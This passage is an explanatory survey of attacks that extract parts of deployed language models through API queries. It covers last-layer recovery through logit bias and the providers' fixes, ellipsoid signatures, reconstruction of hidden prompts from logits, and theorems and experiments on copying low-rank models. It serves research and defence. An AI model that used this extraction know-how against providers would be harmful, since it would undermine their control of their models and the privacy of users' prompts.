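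Singular values can also reveal which type of normalization a model uses. LayerNorm, one common type, subtracts the mean of the hidden vector, which removes one dimension. The model then usually adds a fixed vector that hides the reduction. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector over all prompts, the fixed vector cancels and the rank falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in ada and babbage. The drop does not occur in models that use RMSNorm, the other common type.

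The last layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The attack mattered because it showed that an outsider could obtain any exact weights at all from a deployed transformer.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues had thought of the attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. In December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable and gave them 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities.

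OpenAI kept both features but stopped logit bias from changing the reported log-probabilities. A user described this in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and noted that the bias still influenced which token the model chose. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the change happened around 4 March, and users could now see the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5. The extra tokens help this attack little, because it needs the logits of more than h tokens for each prompt.

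Anthropic's API had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work there. A minor option had made the difference.

The changes make the attack more expensive, but the version that uses only the winning token still works in principle, and OpenAI still offers the logit bias on supported chat models. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the most expensive step, finding a basis for the logits, is needed only once per model. Anyone could publish the basis, and others could then fill in new outputs at a much lower cost.

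### An ellipsoid that identifies the model

Later work has found that the logits of most current models lie on the surface of an ellipsoid inside their h-dimensional space. These models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, and the last layer, a linear map, turns that sphere into an ellipsoid.

If the toy model rescaled its hidden vectors to length 1, the logit of A would be 2g₁ and the logit of C would be g₂, with g₁² + g₂² = 1. Plotting the logit of C against the logit of A would give an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. From this shape, the attacker could infer that the row for A is twice as long as the row for C and perpendicular to it, which the rank alone does not determine. In general, the ellipsoid determines the lengths of the rows of W and the angles between them. The attacker then knows W up to a rotation or reflection,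 which no query can determine.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculate in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that it is impractical for large models. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so the attacker needs at least that many outputs. The toy model requires 5, but a model of width 4,096 requires 8,394,752. At September 2025 prices, the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming the latter has a width of 4,650. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid also grows with the sixth power of the width. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, the paper estimates thousands of years, but this is only a rough guide because it is extrapolated from times measured at widths of at most 256.

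Checking whether an output lies on a known ellipsoid takes little computation, though. Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid as a signature to identify which model produced an output. They tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, all open models. Every output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it than to any other. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint before it.

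Their 2024 paper had already used the h-dimensional space as a signature, for example to detect when a provider silently updates a model. If the logits change but the space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. But this linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered the space can project another model's outputs onto it. The ellipsoid is harder to forge because every known method requires fitting it first. It is still less secure than a cryptographic signature, since the work needed to forge it grows only polynomially with the width.

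Using either signature requires access to log-probabilities. In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a few models through workarounds.

A model's outputs can also reveal its input. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the low-dimensional space to compress next-token probabilities over several steps, then trained a model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from them. They recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, in one case 60% of the time instead of 17%. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the top 20 logits can predict details of the input that the user had not asked about, with better than chance accuracy after training on as few as 100 examples.

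### Why the method stops at one layer

The attack works because the logits depend linearly on the hidden vector. The layers below are not linear, so their outputs can span many more dimensions than their inputs. For example, a layer that turns a number s into (s, s²) produces (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) from the inputs 1, 2 and 3. These vectors span two dimensions, although the input has only one.

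Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, shows the same effect in a toy network. A nonlinear layer turned an 8-dimensional input into hidden vectors that spanned 40 of 64 available dimensions. The singular values dropped cleanly at 40 and did not reveal the 8-dimensional bottleneck. Measuring the dimension locally, among nearby outputs, gave 7 to 8. An attacker might therefore detect a nonlinear bottleneck, but detecting it does not reveal the weights that created it.

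Some of those weights may be impossible to recover. In the same network, one matrix in the nonlinear layer has 2,048 entries, but its inputs use only 8 of 64 directions. What the matrix does in the other 56 never affects an output, so it can change freely in 1,792 dimensions, or 87.5% of the total. That share probably doesn't carry over to real models, whose layers may use nearly all of their input directions. Khilar leaves realistic architectures as an open question.

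Nonlinearity alone does not make recovery impossible. Bhattamishra and colleagues extend their query method for a single attention head to a one-layer transformer, if the learner also has an algorithm for the feed-forward part. But their method requires direct control over the vectors that enter the layer, which an API user does not have.

The last layer is also not enough to copy the model's behaviour. It determines which logit vectors are possible, but not which one the model produces for a new prompt, so the attacker has to keep querying the original. For low-rank models, Kakade and colleagues' operators solve this problem by updating the coefficients each time a token is added to the text. The softmax bottleneck provides no such rule because it doesn't relate the logits at one step to those at the next. The first evidence of a usable relation in real models came in October 2025, when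 Golowich and colleagues found that the logits of whole continuations have approximately low rank.

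## November 2024: Liu and Moitra copy any low-rank model from samples

In November 2024, Liu and Moitra proved that conditional queries are enough to copy any low-rank model efficiently, whatever its fidelity, as Kakade and colleagues had suspected.

Liu and Moitra presented their Theorem 1.3 in June 2025 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The theorem covers every distribution of rank S over texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. For any tolerance η between 0 and 1, the number of conditional queries and the computing time are polynomial in S, V, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner obtains a description of a distribution within total variation distance η of the original, and an efficient way to sample from the learned distribution.

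The learner makes all its queries before it generates anything. Once it has the description, it can write any number of texts without contacting the API again.

The theorem applies to every HMM with at most S hidden states, including noisy parity and the models with exponentially small fidelity. Like the 2023 algorithms, the new algorithm describes a model by basis histories and the measurements taken after them, and it does not recover the original parameters. Unlike them, it picks basis histories in a way that keeps the coefficients small, and it corrects the coefficients after every token it generates.

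### Exact answers about a slightly different model

The 2023 exact-probability algorithm fails with estimated probabilities because it treats every discrepancy as a new dimension. Liu and Moitra's learner first uses samples to produce probabilities that are exact for a slightly different model.

The possible histories form a tree. The empty history is the root, and each history has one branch for every token that could come next. To estimate the probability of a future after a history, the learner samples next tokens at each node along the future's path and multiplies the observed frequencies, as in Kakade and colleagues' second algorithm. But the learner measures the frequencies at each node only once and reuses them whenever a later calculation passes through that node.

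Suppose that the true probability of *a* after some history is 0.70 and the learner measures 0.69. It stores this measurement and uses 0.69 for every future that starts with *a* and 0.31 for every future that starts with *b*. If it measured the node again for each future, it might use 0.69 for *a* and 0.32 for *b*, which add up to 1.01, so no model could have these probabilities. Storing the frequencies makes all the answers consistent with a single model close to the true one. The learner never visits most of the tree, but it could measure any missing node the same way when needed.

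The nearby model is accurate after rare histories as well as common ones. If each next-token distribution is within ε/T of the truth in total variation, then the distribution of complete futures after any history is within ε. The learner also raises very small frequencies slightly, so that every token has a positive probability after every history and later steps can divide by probabilities and take their logarithms.

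The nearby model generally doesn't have low rank, because measurement noise adds slight variation in every direction. The learner therefore has to find a low-dimensional structure that fits the predictions only approximately.

### Replacing long vectors with short ones

The full vector of predictions after a history is still far too long to store. Kakade and colleagues stored only averages of the scores Pr[f | h]/d(f), where d(f) is the average probability of the future f over n chosen histories. Liu and Moitra keep the scores themselves. Their learner draws m random futures f₁, …, f_m from the average of the n distributions and represents each history by the vector

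v(h) = (1/m) · (Pr[f₁ | h]/d(f₁), …, Pr[f_m | h]/d(f_m)).

On average, this preserves the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) of every linear combination of the original vectors. In a combination with coefficients c(h), a future f contributes |Σ c(h) · Pr[f | h]| to the norm. The learner draws f with probability d(f) and divides its contribution by d(f), so the two factors cancel.

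In the two-state HMM from the earlier sections, the predictions after aa and bb differ by 0.804 in L1 norm, which is a total variation distance of 0.402. A random future is aa or bb with probability 0.644, and its scores for the two histories then differ by 1.12. Otherwise they differ by 0.22, so the average difference is also 0.804. If the learner drew ten futures and six of them were aa or bb, it would estimate the L1 distance as 0.76.

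The learner draws futures from the average over the chosen histories, so no score can exceed n, and a moderate number of samples gives a reliable estimate. If it drew futures uniformly instead, it could miss all the important ones. For example, a history that always leads to the same 50-bit string would almost certainly get a vector of zeros.

The same m futures must give accurate estimates for every combination of histories at once. Liu and Moitra prove that they do by placing a fine grid over the possible coefficients. The probability of a large error at any one grid point is so small that the estimate is probably accurate at all of them, and combinations between grid points behave almost the same as those at nearby points. The number of futures the learner needs for this is polynomial in the number of histories and the desired accuracy, and it does not depend on how many futures exist.

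### Choosing a basis with small coefficients

A barycentric spanner is a subset of a collection of vectors such that every vector in the collection is a linear combination of the subset with coefficients between −1 and 1. This avoids large coefficients, which amplify errors. In the two-state HMM, for example, writing bb as a combination of aa and ab takes a coefficient of 1.665. If the learner knows the predictions after each of the S histories in the spanner to within ε, it can compute the predictions after any other history in the collection to within Sε.

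Awerbuch and Kleinberg introduced the term, according to *Sampling Algorithms and Coresets for Lp Regression* (2007). Herman Auerbach had earlier proved that every finite-dimensional normed space has a basis of this kind.

Every finite collection of vectors has a barycentric spanner. *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (2018) gives a short proof, which uses determinants. Suppose that the vectors span an S-dimensional space, and write each one as a list of S coordinates in that space. Among all choices of S vectors from the collection, take the choice b₁, …, b_S whose determinant has the largest absolute value. Any vector v in the collection is a combination

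v = c₁b₁ + … + c_S b_S.

Now replace one of the basis vectors, b_j, with v. The other basis vectors are still columns of the matrix, so their multiples in v do not affect the determinant, and

det(b₁, …, v, …, b_S) = c_j · det(b₁, …, b_j, …, b_S).

The new determinant can't exceed the old one in absolute value, because the old one was the largest possible. The old one is also nonzero, so |c_j| ≤ 1. The same argument works for every j, which completes the proof.

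In the two-state HMM, the coordinates of a history can be the probabilities of the two hidden states. The determinant for two histories is then the difference between their probabilities of state 1, which are 0.835 after aa, 0.433 after ab, 0.567 after ba and 0.165 after bb. The pair aa and bb has the largest determinant, 0.67, so it forms a barycentric spanner. The pair aa and ab has a determinant of 0.40. The ratio of the two determinants before rounding is 1.665, the coefficient that was too large. The learner can compare determinants without knowing the hidden states, because a change of coordinates multiplies all of them by the same number.

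Comparing all choices of S histories would take too long. A learner that accepts coefficients up to 2 in absolute value can start from any basis whose determinant is not too close to zero and improve it by swapping. When a history has a coefficient above 2 in absolute value, the learner substitutes it for the corresponding basis history, which more than doubles the determinant. The determinant is bounded, so the swaps soon stop. *Volumetric Spanners* (2013) gives Awerbuch and Kleinberg's bound for their version of this method, which is on the order of S² log S searches, each for the vector that maximises some linear function.

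### Covering nearly all histories

The learner cannot check exponentially many histories either, so it samples some and looks for a spanner among them. With high probability, this spanner also works for nearly all the other histories that the model would generate.

A short calculation for a model of rank exactly 2 shows why. Suppose the learner samples 2,000 histories of the same length, and combinations of some two of them, with coefficients between −1 and 1, cover less than 99% of the histories the model writes. For any given pair like this, the probability that the other 1,998 samples all land in the covered part is at most 0.99¹⁹⁹⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. There are about two million pairs, so the probability that any pair covers the whole sample but less than 99% of the model's histories is less than 0.4%. A spanner for the sample covers all the sampled histories, so it very probably covers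 at least 99% of the model's histories.

Liu and Moitra's lemma uses a cruder count of (S/ε)¹⁰ · log(1/δ) samples, where ε is the fraction of histories that may remain uncovered and δ is the probability of failure. In the rank-2 example, this is more than 10²³ histories instead of 2,000. The exponents in the proof are therefore a poor guide to what a careful version of the algorithm would need.

With noisy measurements, the learner computes the singular values of the matrix of short vectors and drops every direction whose singular value is below a threshold. It then finds a spanner in the remaining directions, which gives at most S basis histories per length. For all but a small fraction of the model's histories, some combination of the basis histories' predictions, with coefficients of at most 2S, closely approximates the history's own predictions.

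The threshold removes noise, but also real directions that are too weak to measure. In the password model, for example, the learner would almost certainly miss the password and copy a fair coin instead, which is accurate enough.

Kakade and colleagues had found no safe way to drop weak directions, because their error analysis compared the copy with a true low-rank model. Liu and Moitra instead compare the copy's predictions directly with those of the nearby model, which doesn't need to have low rank.

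### Writing text with the copy

For each length, the learner stores the basis histories and their next-token probabilities. It also stores short vectors for these histories and for every one-token extension of the basis histories at the previous length. It does not compute operators in advance. Instead, it works out how to move from one basis to the next as it writes:

1. It combines the next-token probabilities of the basis histories, using the current coefficients, and draws a token o.
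2. It multiplies the coefficient of each basis history h by Pr[o | h]/Pr[o | x], where x is the text so far. This is an application of Bayes' rule, as Moitra points out in his talk, and gives coefficients for the extended histories ho.
3. It finds coefficients for the basis histories at the next length that describe nearly the same distribution of futures.

For example, after ab the coefficients in the two-state HMM are 0.40 for aa and 0.60 for bb. Suppose the learner draws a, which has probability 0.70 after aa, 0.30 after bb and 0.46 after ab. The coefficients become 0.61 for aaa and 0.39 for bba. If the basis at length three is aaa and bbb, the learner then rewrites bba as 0.43 times aaa plus 0.57 times bbb. The final coefficients are 0.78 for aaa and 0.22 for bbb, the same as with the exact operators.

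When the numbers are noisy, the third step can produce larger coefficients than any real history requires, and the error can grow by some factor at every token. The learner should therefore move its estimate back into the set K of distributions that have small coefficients. The true distribution z lies in K, or very close to it, but its location is unknown, and the learner has only its current estimate, w.

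### Why the nearest point can be the wrong one

An obvious choice is the point z′ in K with the smallest L1 distance to w. Since z′ is at least as close to w as z is, the triangle inequality gives

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖z′ − w‖ + ‖w − z‖ ≤ 2‖w − z‖.

The error can really double. Suppose there are four possible futures, and let

w = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

z = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25)

z′ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15).

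Let K be the line segment from z to z′. Every point on K has L1 distance 0.2 from w, so the learner may well choose z′, whose distance from z is 0.4. Breaking the tie differently would not solve the problem in general, because shifting z′ slightly towards w makes it the only nearest point. If the error doubled like this at every token, an error of 0.001 could exceed 1 after ten tokens.

Liu and Moitra instead choose the point z* in K that minimises the KL divergence from z* to w, written KL(z*‖w). This projection has a property that L1 projection lacks. For every point z in K,

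KL(z‖z*) ≤ KL(z‖w).

So the projection can't increase the learner's error, measured this way, whichever point of K is true. In the example with four futures, the projection is the midpoint of the segment, (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20), and the divergence from z falls from 0.041 to 0.021.

The proof uses the fact that K is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Start at z* and move slightly towards z. This stays inside K, so it cannot reduce the divergence to w, which was already as small as possible. The rate of change of the divergence is therefore not negative:

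Σ (z_j − z*_j) · (log(z*_j/w_j) + 1) ≥ 0.

The entries of z and z* both add up to 1, so the "+ 1" contributes nothing, and

Σ z_j log(z*_j/w_j) ≥ Σ z*_j log(z*_j/w_j).

The left-hand side equals KL(z‖w) − KL(z‖z*), and the right-hand side is KL(z*‖w). Hence KL(z‖z*) is smaller than KL(z‖w) by at least KL(z*‖w), which is never negative.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and let K contain all distributions whose third entry is at least 0.2. The projection raises the third entry to 0.2 and shrinks the other two in proportion, which gives (0.533, 0.267, 0.2). The learner can compute this without knowing the true distribution. If the true distribution is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the divergence falls from 0.237 to 0.111. The proof guarantees a drop of at least KL(z*‖w), which is 0.044 here, and the actual drop is 0.126.

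### Adding up the errors

In practice, the learner computes the projection with the short vectors, which preserve KL divergence only approximately. It also truncates the divergence by replacing values below a tiny positive floor with the floor, because a combination with negative coefficients can assign a future a negative probability, which has no logarithm. At each token, it looks for coefficients of size at most 3S whose combined vector has entries that are above the floor and sum to 1. Standard methods solve this convex optimisation problem efficiently.

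On average, drawing a token does not increase the error, measured by KL divergence. The divergence between two distributions over complete futures equals the divergence between their next-token distributions, which is never negative, plus the expected divergence between their distributions over the remaining text.

Only the approximations add to the error. Liu and Moitra prove that each token adds at most 3√ε to the average KL divergence, where ε measures the accuracy of the learned numbers. The error therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives a final distance of at most 10T · ε^0.1 for a text of T tokens. Histories that the basis does not cover well are rare enough to fit within this bound.

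The copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every token it generates. Liu and Moitra compare this with o1, OpenAI's first model to spend extra computation on reasoning before it answers, and suggest that extra computation during generation can greatly improve a model's output. The comparison is loose, since the optimisation only corrects numerical errors. Liu and Moitra don't prove that a method without this extra computation would fail.

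Their theorem bounds the time to generate a text by a polynomial in S, V, T and log(1/η). This bound seems too low for the algorithm as written, because the optimisation uses every entry of the short vectors, and the number of entries is polynomial in 1/η. It is safer to assume a generation time polynomial in 1/η, which would still make the copy efficient in the theoretical sense.

### The cost of one next-token distribution

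Liu and Moitra do not calculate the exponents in their bound, and their paper contains no experiments. The number of samples needed for the most basic step, measuring the next-token distribution after a single history, gives a first idea of how practical the algorithm is.

The learner submits the history m times and counts the tokens. For a token with probability p, the expected error of the observed frequency is at most √(p/m). The sum of √p over V tokens is at most √V, and total variation distance is half the sum of the errors. The expected distance is therefore at most

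½ √(V/m),

a bound that *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) also uses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, guaranteeing an expected distance of 0.01 takes

m = 100,000 / (4 × 0.01²) = 250 million samples.

That is the number of samples needed for one history. To keep futures of 100 tokens within a distance of 0.01, the learner would need next-token distributions accurate to 0.0001, which takes 2.5 trillion samples per history by the same formula.

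These are worst-case numbers, which must hold even if all 100,000 tokens are about equally likely. In that case the learner would need about 160 million samples to get within a distance of 0.01. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) note in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of samples at least proportional to V/ε², where ε is the desired distance.

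A language model's next-token distribution is usually much more concentrated, so learning it takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues quote a finer bound, due to Berend and Kontorovich, which adds two terms. The first is the total probability of all tokens rarer than 1/m. The second is the sum of √p over the other tokens, divided by 2√m. Suppose that ten tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally and the other 99,990 tokens share the rest. About 31,000 samples then guarantee an expected distance of 0.01, roughly 8,000 times fewer than before. The learner will never see most of the rare tokens, but together they account for only 0.1% of the probability.

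The learner doesn't need to know in advance how concentrated a distribution is, because Cohen and colleagues prove an error bound that uses only the observed frequencies. A practical attack could stop sampling once that bound was small enough. Liu and Moitra's proof doesn't take advantage of this. It requires every token's probability to be accurate to within ε/(10V), which is 10⁻⁸ for this vocabulary and ε = 0.01. For a token with probability near one half, it takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ samples just to bring the standard error down to that level.

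### Why polynomial does not mean cheap

The learner also has a very large number of distributions to measure. With 1,000 basis histories and 100,000 tokens, there are 100 million one-token extensions at each length, and the learner needs a short vector for each. If each vector has only 1,000 entries, and each entry is the probability of a 100-token future, the learner may have to measure 10¹³ next-token distributions for a single length. At 31,000 samples each, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ queries.

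The proof itself needs far more. To achieve a final distance of η, Liu and Moitra set the accuracy ε to (0.1η/T)¹⁰. For texts of T = 100 tokens and η = 0.01, ε is 10⁻⁵⁰. The number of random futures in their dimension-reduction step is proportional to 1/ε², so it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰.

For texts of 100 bits, brute force would take fewer queries than this. There are about 10³⁰ histories, and sampling the next bit 50 million times after each one would take fewer than 10³⁸ queries and give an expected distance of at most 0.01. The polynomial bound is lower only for longer texts, because doubling the length multiplies 1/ε² by 2²⁰, or about a million, but squares the number of histories.

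The bound is an upper limit. Nobody has shown that an attacker needs that many queries, and the calculation with 2,000 histories suggests that at least one part of the bound is extremely loose. But nobody has shown that a version of this algorithm would be practical for a vocabulary of realistic size. The theorem does establish that no low-rank model is safe merely because the number of possible texts grows exponentially.

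Liu and Moitra propose rank as a rough measure of how hard a model is to steal. Their theorem shows that low-rank models are easy to copy, but some high-rank models are too. A model that repeats its prompt, for example, has enormous rank and is trivial to reproduce. The theorem therefore does not show how hard it is to steal modern language models, whose probability matrices have high rank.

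## October 2025: real language models have approximately low logit rank

Liu and Moitra's theorem covers every low-rank model, but modern language models do not have low rank, partly because they can repeat a string on request. Golowich and colleagues add that ordinary text also makes the rank high. If you sample a few histories, the futures that a real model would write after each one hardly overlap. A recipe and a court ruling, for example, have almost no plausible 50-word continuations in common. The columns of the probability matrix then have their large entries in different places, so none is a combination of the others. HMMs do have low rank, but they are too simple to produce meaningful language.

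In October 2025, Golowich and colleagues proposed measuring the rank of a matrix of logits instead of probabilities. They found that this matrix was approximately low rank in every trained model they tested. They presented the work at ICLR 2026.

### The extended logit matrix

The extended logit matrix has a row for every history h and a column for every pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry is the mean-centred logit of z after the text hf, which is the history followed by the future. (In the probability matrix, histories were the columns. Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the rank.)

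The row for a history h is enough to sample a continuation of h. Softmax turns the entries for the empty future into probabilities for the first token. If the first token is o, the entries for the future o give the probabilities for the second token, and so on. A model has logit rank d if d is the maximum rank of such a matrix over all choices of histories and futures.

Low logit rank does not imply low probability rank. Suppose that three histories have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, three tokens have the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and each logit is the history's number times the token's number:

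| History's number | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 |

Every row of logits is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1), so the logits have rank 1, but the probabilities have rank 3. Softmax exponentiates the logits and then divides each row by its sum, which doesn't change the rank. Before the division, the three rows contain 1, eᶻ and (eᶻ)² for a token with number z, so any linear combination of the rows is a polynomial in eᶻ of degree at most 2. Such a polynomial can't be zero for all three tokens unless all its coefficients are zero, because it would have three different roots. The rows are therefore linearly independent. The same argument works for n histories and n tokens, so a model can have logits of rank 1 and next-token probabilities of rank n.

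Combining logits can also describe histories that combining probabilities cannot. The logits for a history with the number 3 are twice the third row minus the second, or (−3, 0, 3), which gives probabilities of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950. The same combination of the probability rows gives −0.06, −0.01 and 1.07, which are not valid probabilities because two are negative and one is greater than 1.

This lets a model represent repetition with few dimensions. Golowich and colleagues consider a model that writes n random bits and then repeats them. The probability matrix at the midpoint has rank 2ⁿ, but a model of logit rank at most n + 1 can approximate this behaviour as closely as desired. For 20 bits, the logit rank is at most 21, compared with a probability rank of 1,048,576.

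Logit rank can also be higher than probability rank. The two-state HMM from the earlier sections has probability rank 2, but its logits already have rank 3 for the histories aa, ab, ba and bb and the futures "nothing", a and b. A theorem about low logit rank therefore doesn't automatically include the earlier theorems as special cases.

### Why the last layer does not explain it

The March 2024 attacks relied on the low rank of the logits for a single next token. Golowich and colleagues show with a simple argument that this low rank puts no useful limit on the rank of the extended matrix.

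Suppose a model's next-token logits are always a multiple of one fixed vector, so they have rank 1. The multiplier can still depend on the preceding text in any way. For example, given 20 bits of text, the multiplier might be 1 if the last ten bits repeat the first ten, and −1 otherwise. With the first ten bits as the history and the last ten as the future, the multipliers form a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, which has full rank, 1,024.

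Low rank in the extended matrix is therefore an additional regularity that a transformer need not have. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) point out in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, a set of Stanford slides on the result, that it fails in the worst case. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models have it.

### Ten thousand histories and ten thousand futures

Golowich and colleagues tested four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and one state-space model, Mamba-1.4b. For the main experiments, they cut histories of 50 to 200 characters from the beginnings of some Wikipedia passages and futures from the ends of others. A typical text hf therefore starts on one subject and switches abruptly to another.

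With 10,000 histories, 10,000 futures and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have 10¹³ entries. For each future, the researchers kept only the 50 tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability after that future alone, without a history before it. This leaves about five billion entries.

They then computed the singular values. The i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^−α, where the exponent α measures how fast the values shrink:

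| Model | Text | α |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b | web pages | 0.539 |
| OLMo-1b | computer code | 0.589 |
| OLMo-1b | mathematics | 0.590 |
| OLMo-1b | scientific papers | 0.598 |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | Wikipedia | 0.374 |

Keeping 200 tokens per future instead of 50 gave 0.543 for OLMo-1b, and keeping 50 random tokens gave 0.527, so the choice of tokens doesn't seem to create the pattern.

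The value ½ is a threshold because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values it drops. If α is above ½, the squares have a finite sum even for an infinitely large matrix, so a fixed rank is enough to achieve any given relative error. If α is below ½, the sum keeps growing with the matrix, and the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. The rank would then grow exponentially with the length of the histories, because the number of histories does. α is above ½ for all the trained models and below ½ for the untrained one.

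Singular values are a weak indicator of how well an approximation predicts text, so the researchers also converted approximate matrices with ranks from 5 to 500 back into next-token distributions and measured their average KL divergence from the model's own. The divergence also followed a power law, and the curves hardly changed when the researchers used as few as 2,500 histories and 2,500 futures.

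To find out when the low-rank structure appears, the researchers repeated the measurement on checkpoints of OLMo-1b, which are copies of the model saved during training. The divergence from a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pre-training and then rose slowly to its final value. Nobody has explained this yet, but one possibility is that a model first learns to predict from the last few words and only later makes much use of earlier text. If a model ignored the history completely, every row of its logit matrix would be the same, so the matrix would have a rank of at most 1.

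The untrained checkpoint is further evidence that the last layer isn't responsible for the low-rank pattern. It has the same architecture as the trained model, and so the same limit on its next-token logits, but it lacks the pattern.

### How slowly the error falls

OLMo-1b's matrix has substantial low-rank structure at the sizes tested. If the fitted power laws held exactly for a matrix with 10,000 rows, a rank-500 approximation would miss about 19% of the sum of squared entries for OLMo-1b, 58% for the untrained version, and 94% for a matrix of independent random numbers with the same shape.

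However, the remaining error falls very slowly as the rank increases. For a very large matrix, the relative error is proportional to r^(½ − α), which is r^−0.036 for OLMo-7b. Halving the error would require increasing the rank by a factor of about 230 million for OLMo-7b and about 86,000 for OLMo-1b.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from the measured exponents that a matrix of constant rank captures 99% of the logit matrix. "Constant" means that the rank does not grow with the matrix, but it can still be large. If OLMo-1b's power law held for all singular values, capturing 99% of the squared size would take a rank of about 10¹⁶. The true rank could be much lower, because the fit leaves out the largest singular value and the first few values don't follow the curve closely. But the exponent alone doesn't show that a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions are enough for an accurate copy.

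The extrapolation to all possible histories is also uncertain. The researchers varied the number of histories only by a factor of four, and they report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. They suspect this is because the first few irregular values matter less in a larger matrix. But the conclusion reverses if the exponent falls below ½, and 0.536 is only slightly above that.

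In December 2025 Golowich and colleagues published a second measurement, using text that the model had generated itself. They took 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens from OLMo2-1b and measured the average absolute error of the logits. The error fell in proportion to about r^−0.1, where r is the rank, so it dropped by only 37% between rank 5 and rank 500. If the trend continued, halving the error would require 1,024 times the rank, and a tenfold reduction would require ten billion times the rank. This decay is still polynomial, but the learning theorem in the same paper requires the error to fall much faster.

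A smooth curve is also weak evidence without a good baseline. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that the logits of a single prediction, sorted from largest to smallest, fall almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of their position. But sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit the same formula about equally well. Only the slope distinguished trained models. It was 1.4 to 1.7 after training and about 0.2 before. Similarly, for the extended logit matrix, the comparison with an untrained model is more informative than the power law itself.

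### Relations that survive nonsense

If the matrix is approximately low rank, its rows must satisfy many approximate linear relations. Golowich and colleagues first checked whether similar rows belong to similar histories. For each of several histories, they found the other history with the closest row, and most pairs were related in meaning. For instance, the closest match for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was one about a Canadian air base.

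They then tested whether the relations depend on the futures. They shuffled all the tokens among the futures of OLMo-1b's matrix, which turned the futures into nonsense, and recomputed the matrix with the same histories. For ranks from 10 to 322, they compared the column spaces of low-rank approximations of the two matrices. These spaces determine which relations hold between the histories. The two spaces overlapped far more than random spaces of the same dimension, so a relation that holds for nonsense futures usually also holds approximately for real ones.

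The spaces of different models also overlapped, including those of Mamba and the transformers. The untrained model's space, however, overlapped with the others only slightly more than expected by chance. Some of the relations therefore seem to come from the texts, or from what the trained models all learned about them, rather than from a particular architecture.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) provides related evidence from natural text by examining how often each token follows a given context. A rank-2,560 approximation of the logits fits these frequencies much better than even the largest models tested do. The result concerns only the next token, and it is an open question whether it would hold for a larger sample of contexts. A small sample can always be fitted with low rank, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of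 rows.

*Logit-linear selection*, a method introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues in 2026, may be another application. It chooses training data that make a model behave as if it had received a certain instruction. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected response, it calculates how much the instruction increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, then keeps the pairs with the largest increase. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect transfers to models other than the one that scored the data. That would fit with shared linear relations, but Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a second set of slides from the reading group, asks whether low logit rank explains it.

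### LinGen: continuing a prompt without submitting it

Golowich and colleagues used the relations between histories to generate text. Their procedure, LinGen, continues a target prompt by querying the model only on other histories:

1. Find coefficients with which the rows of the other histories add up approximately to the target's row.
2. Append the text generated so far to each of the other histories and ask the model for the next-token logits.
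3. Combine these logits using the coefficients, apply softmax and draw a token.
4. Return to step 2 with the longer text.

The coefficients stay the same throughout. This works if a relation that holds for the futures used in step 1 also holds for the text that LinGen generates.

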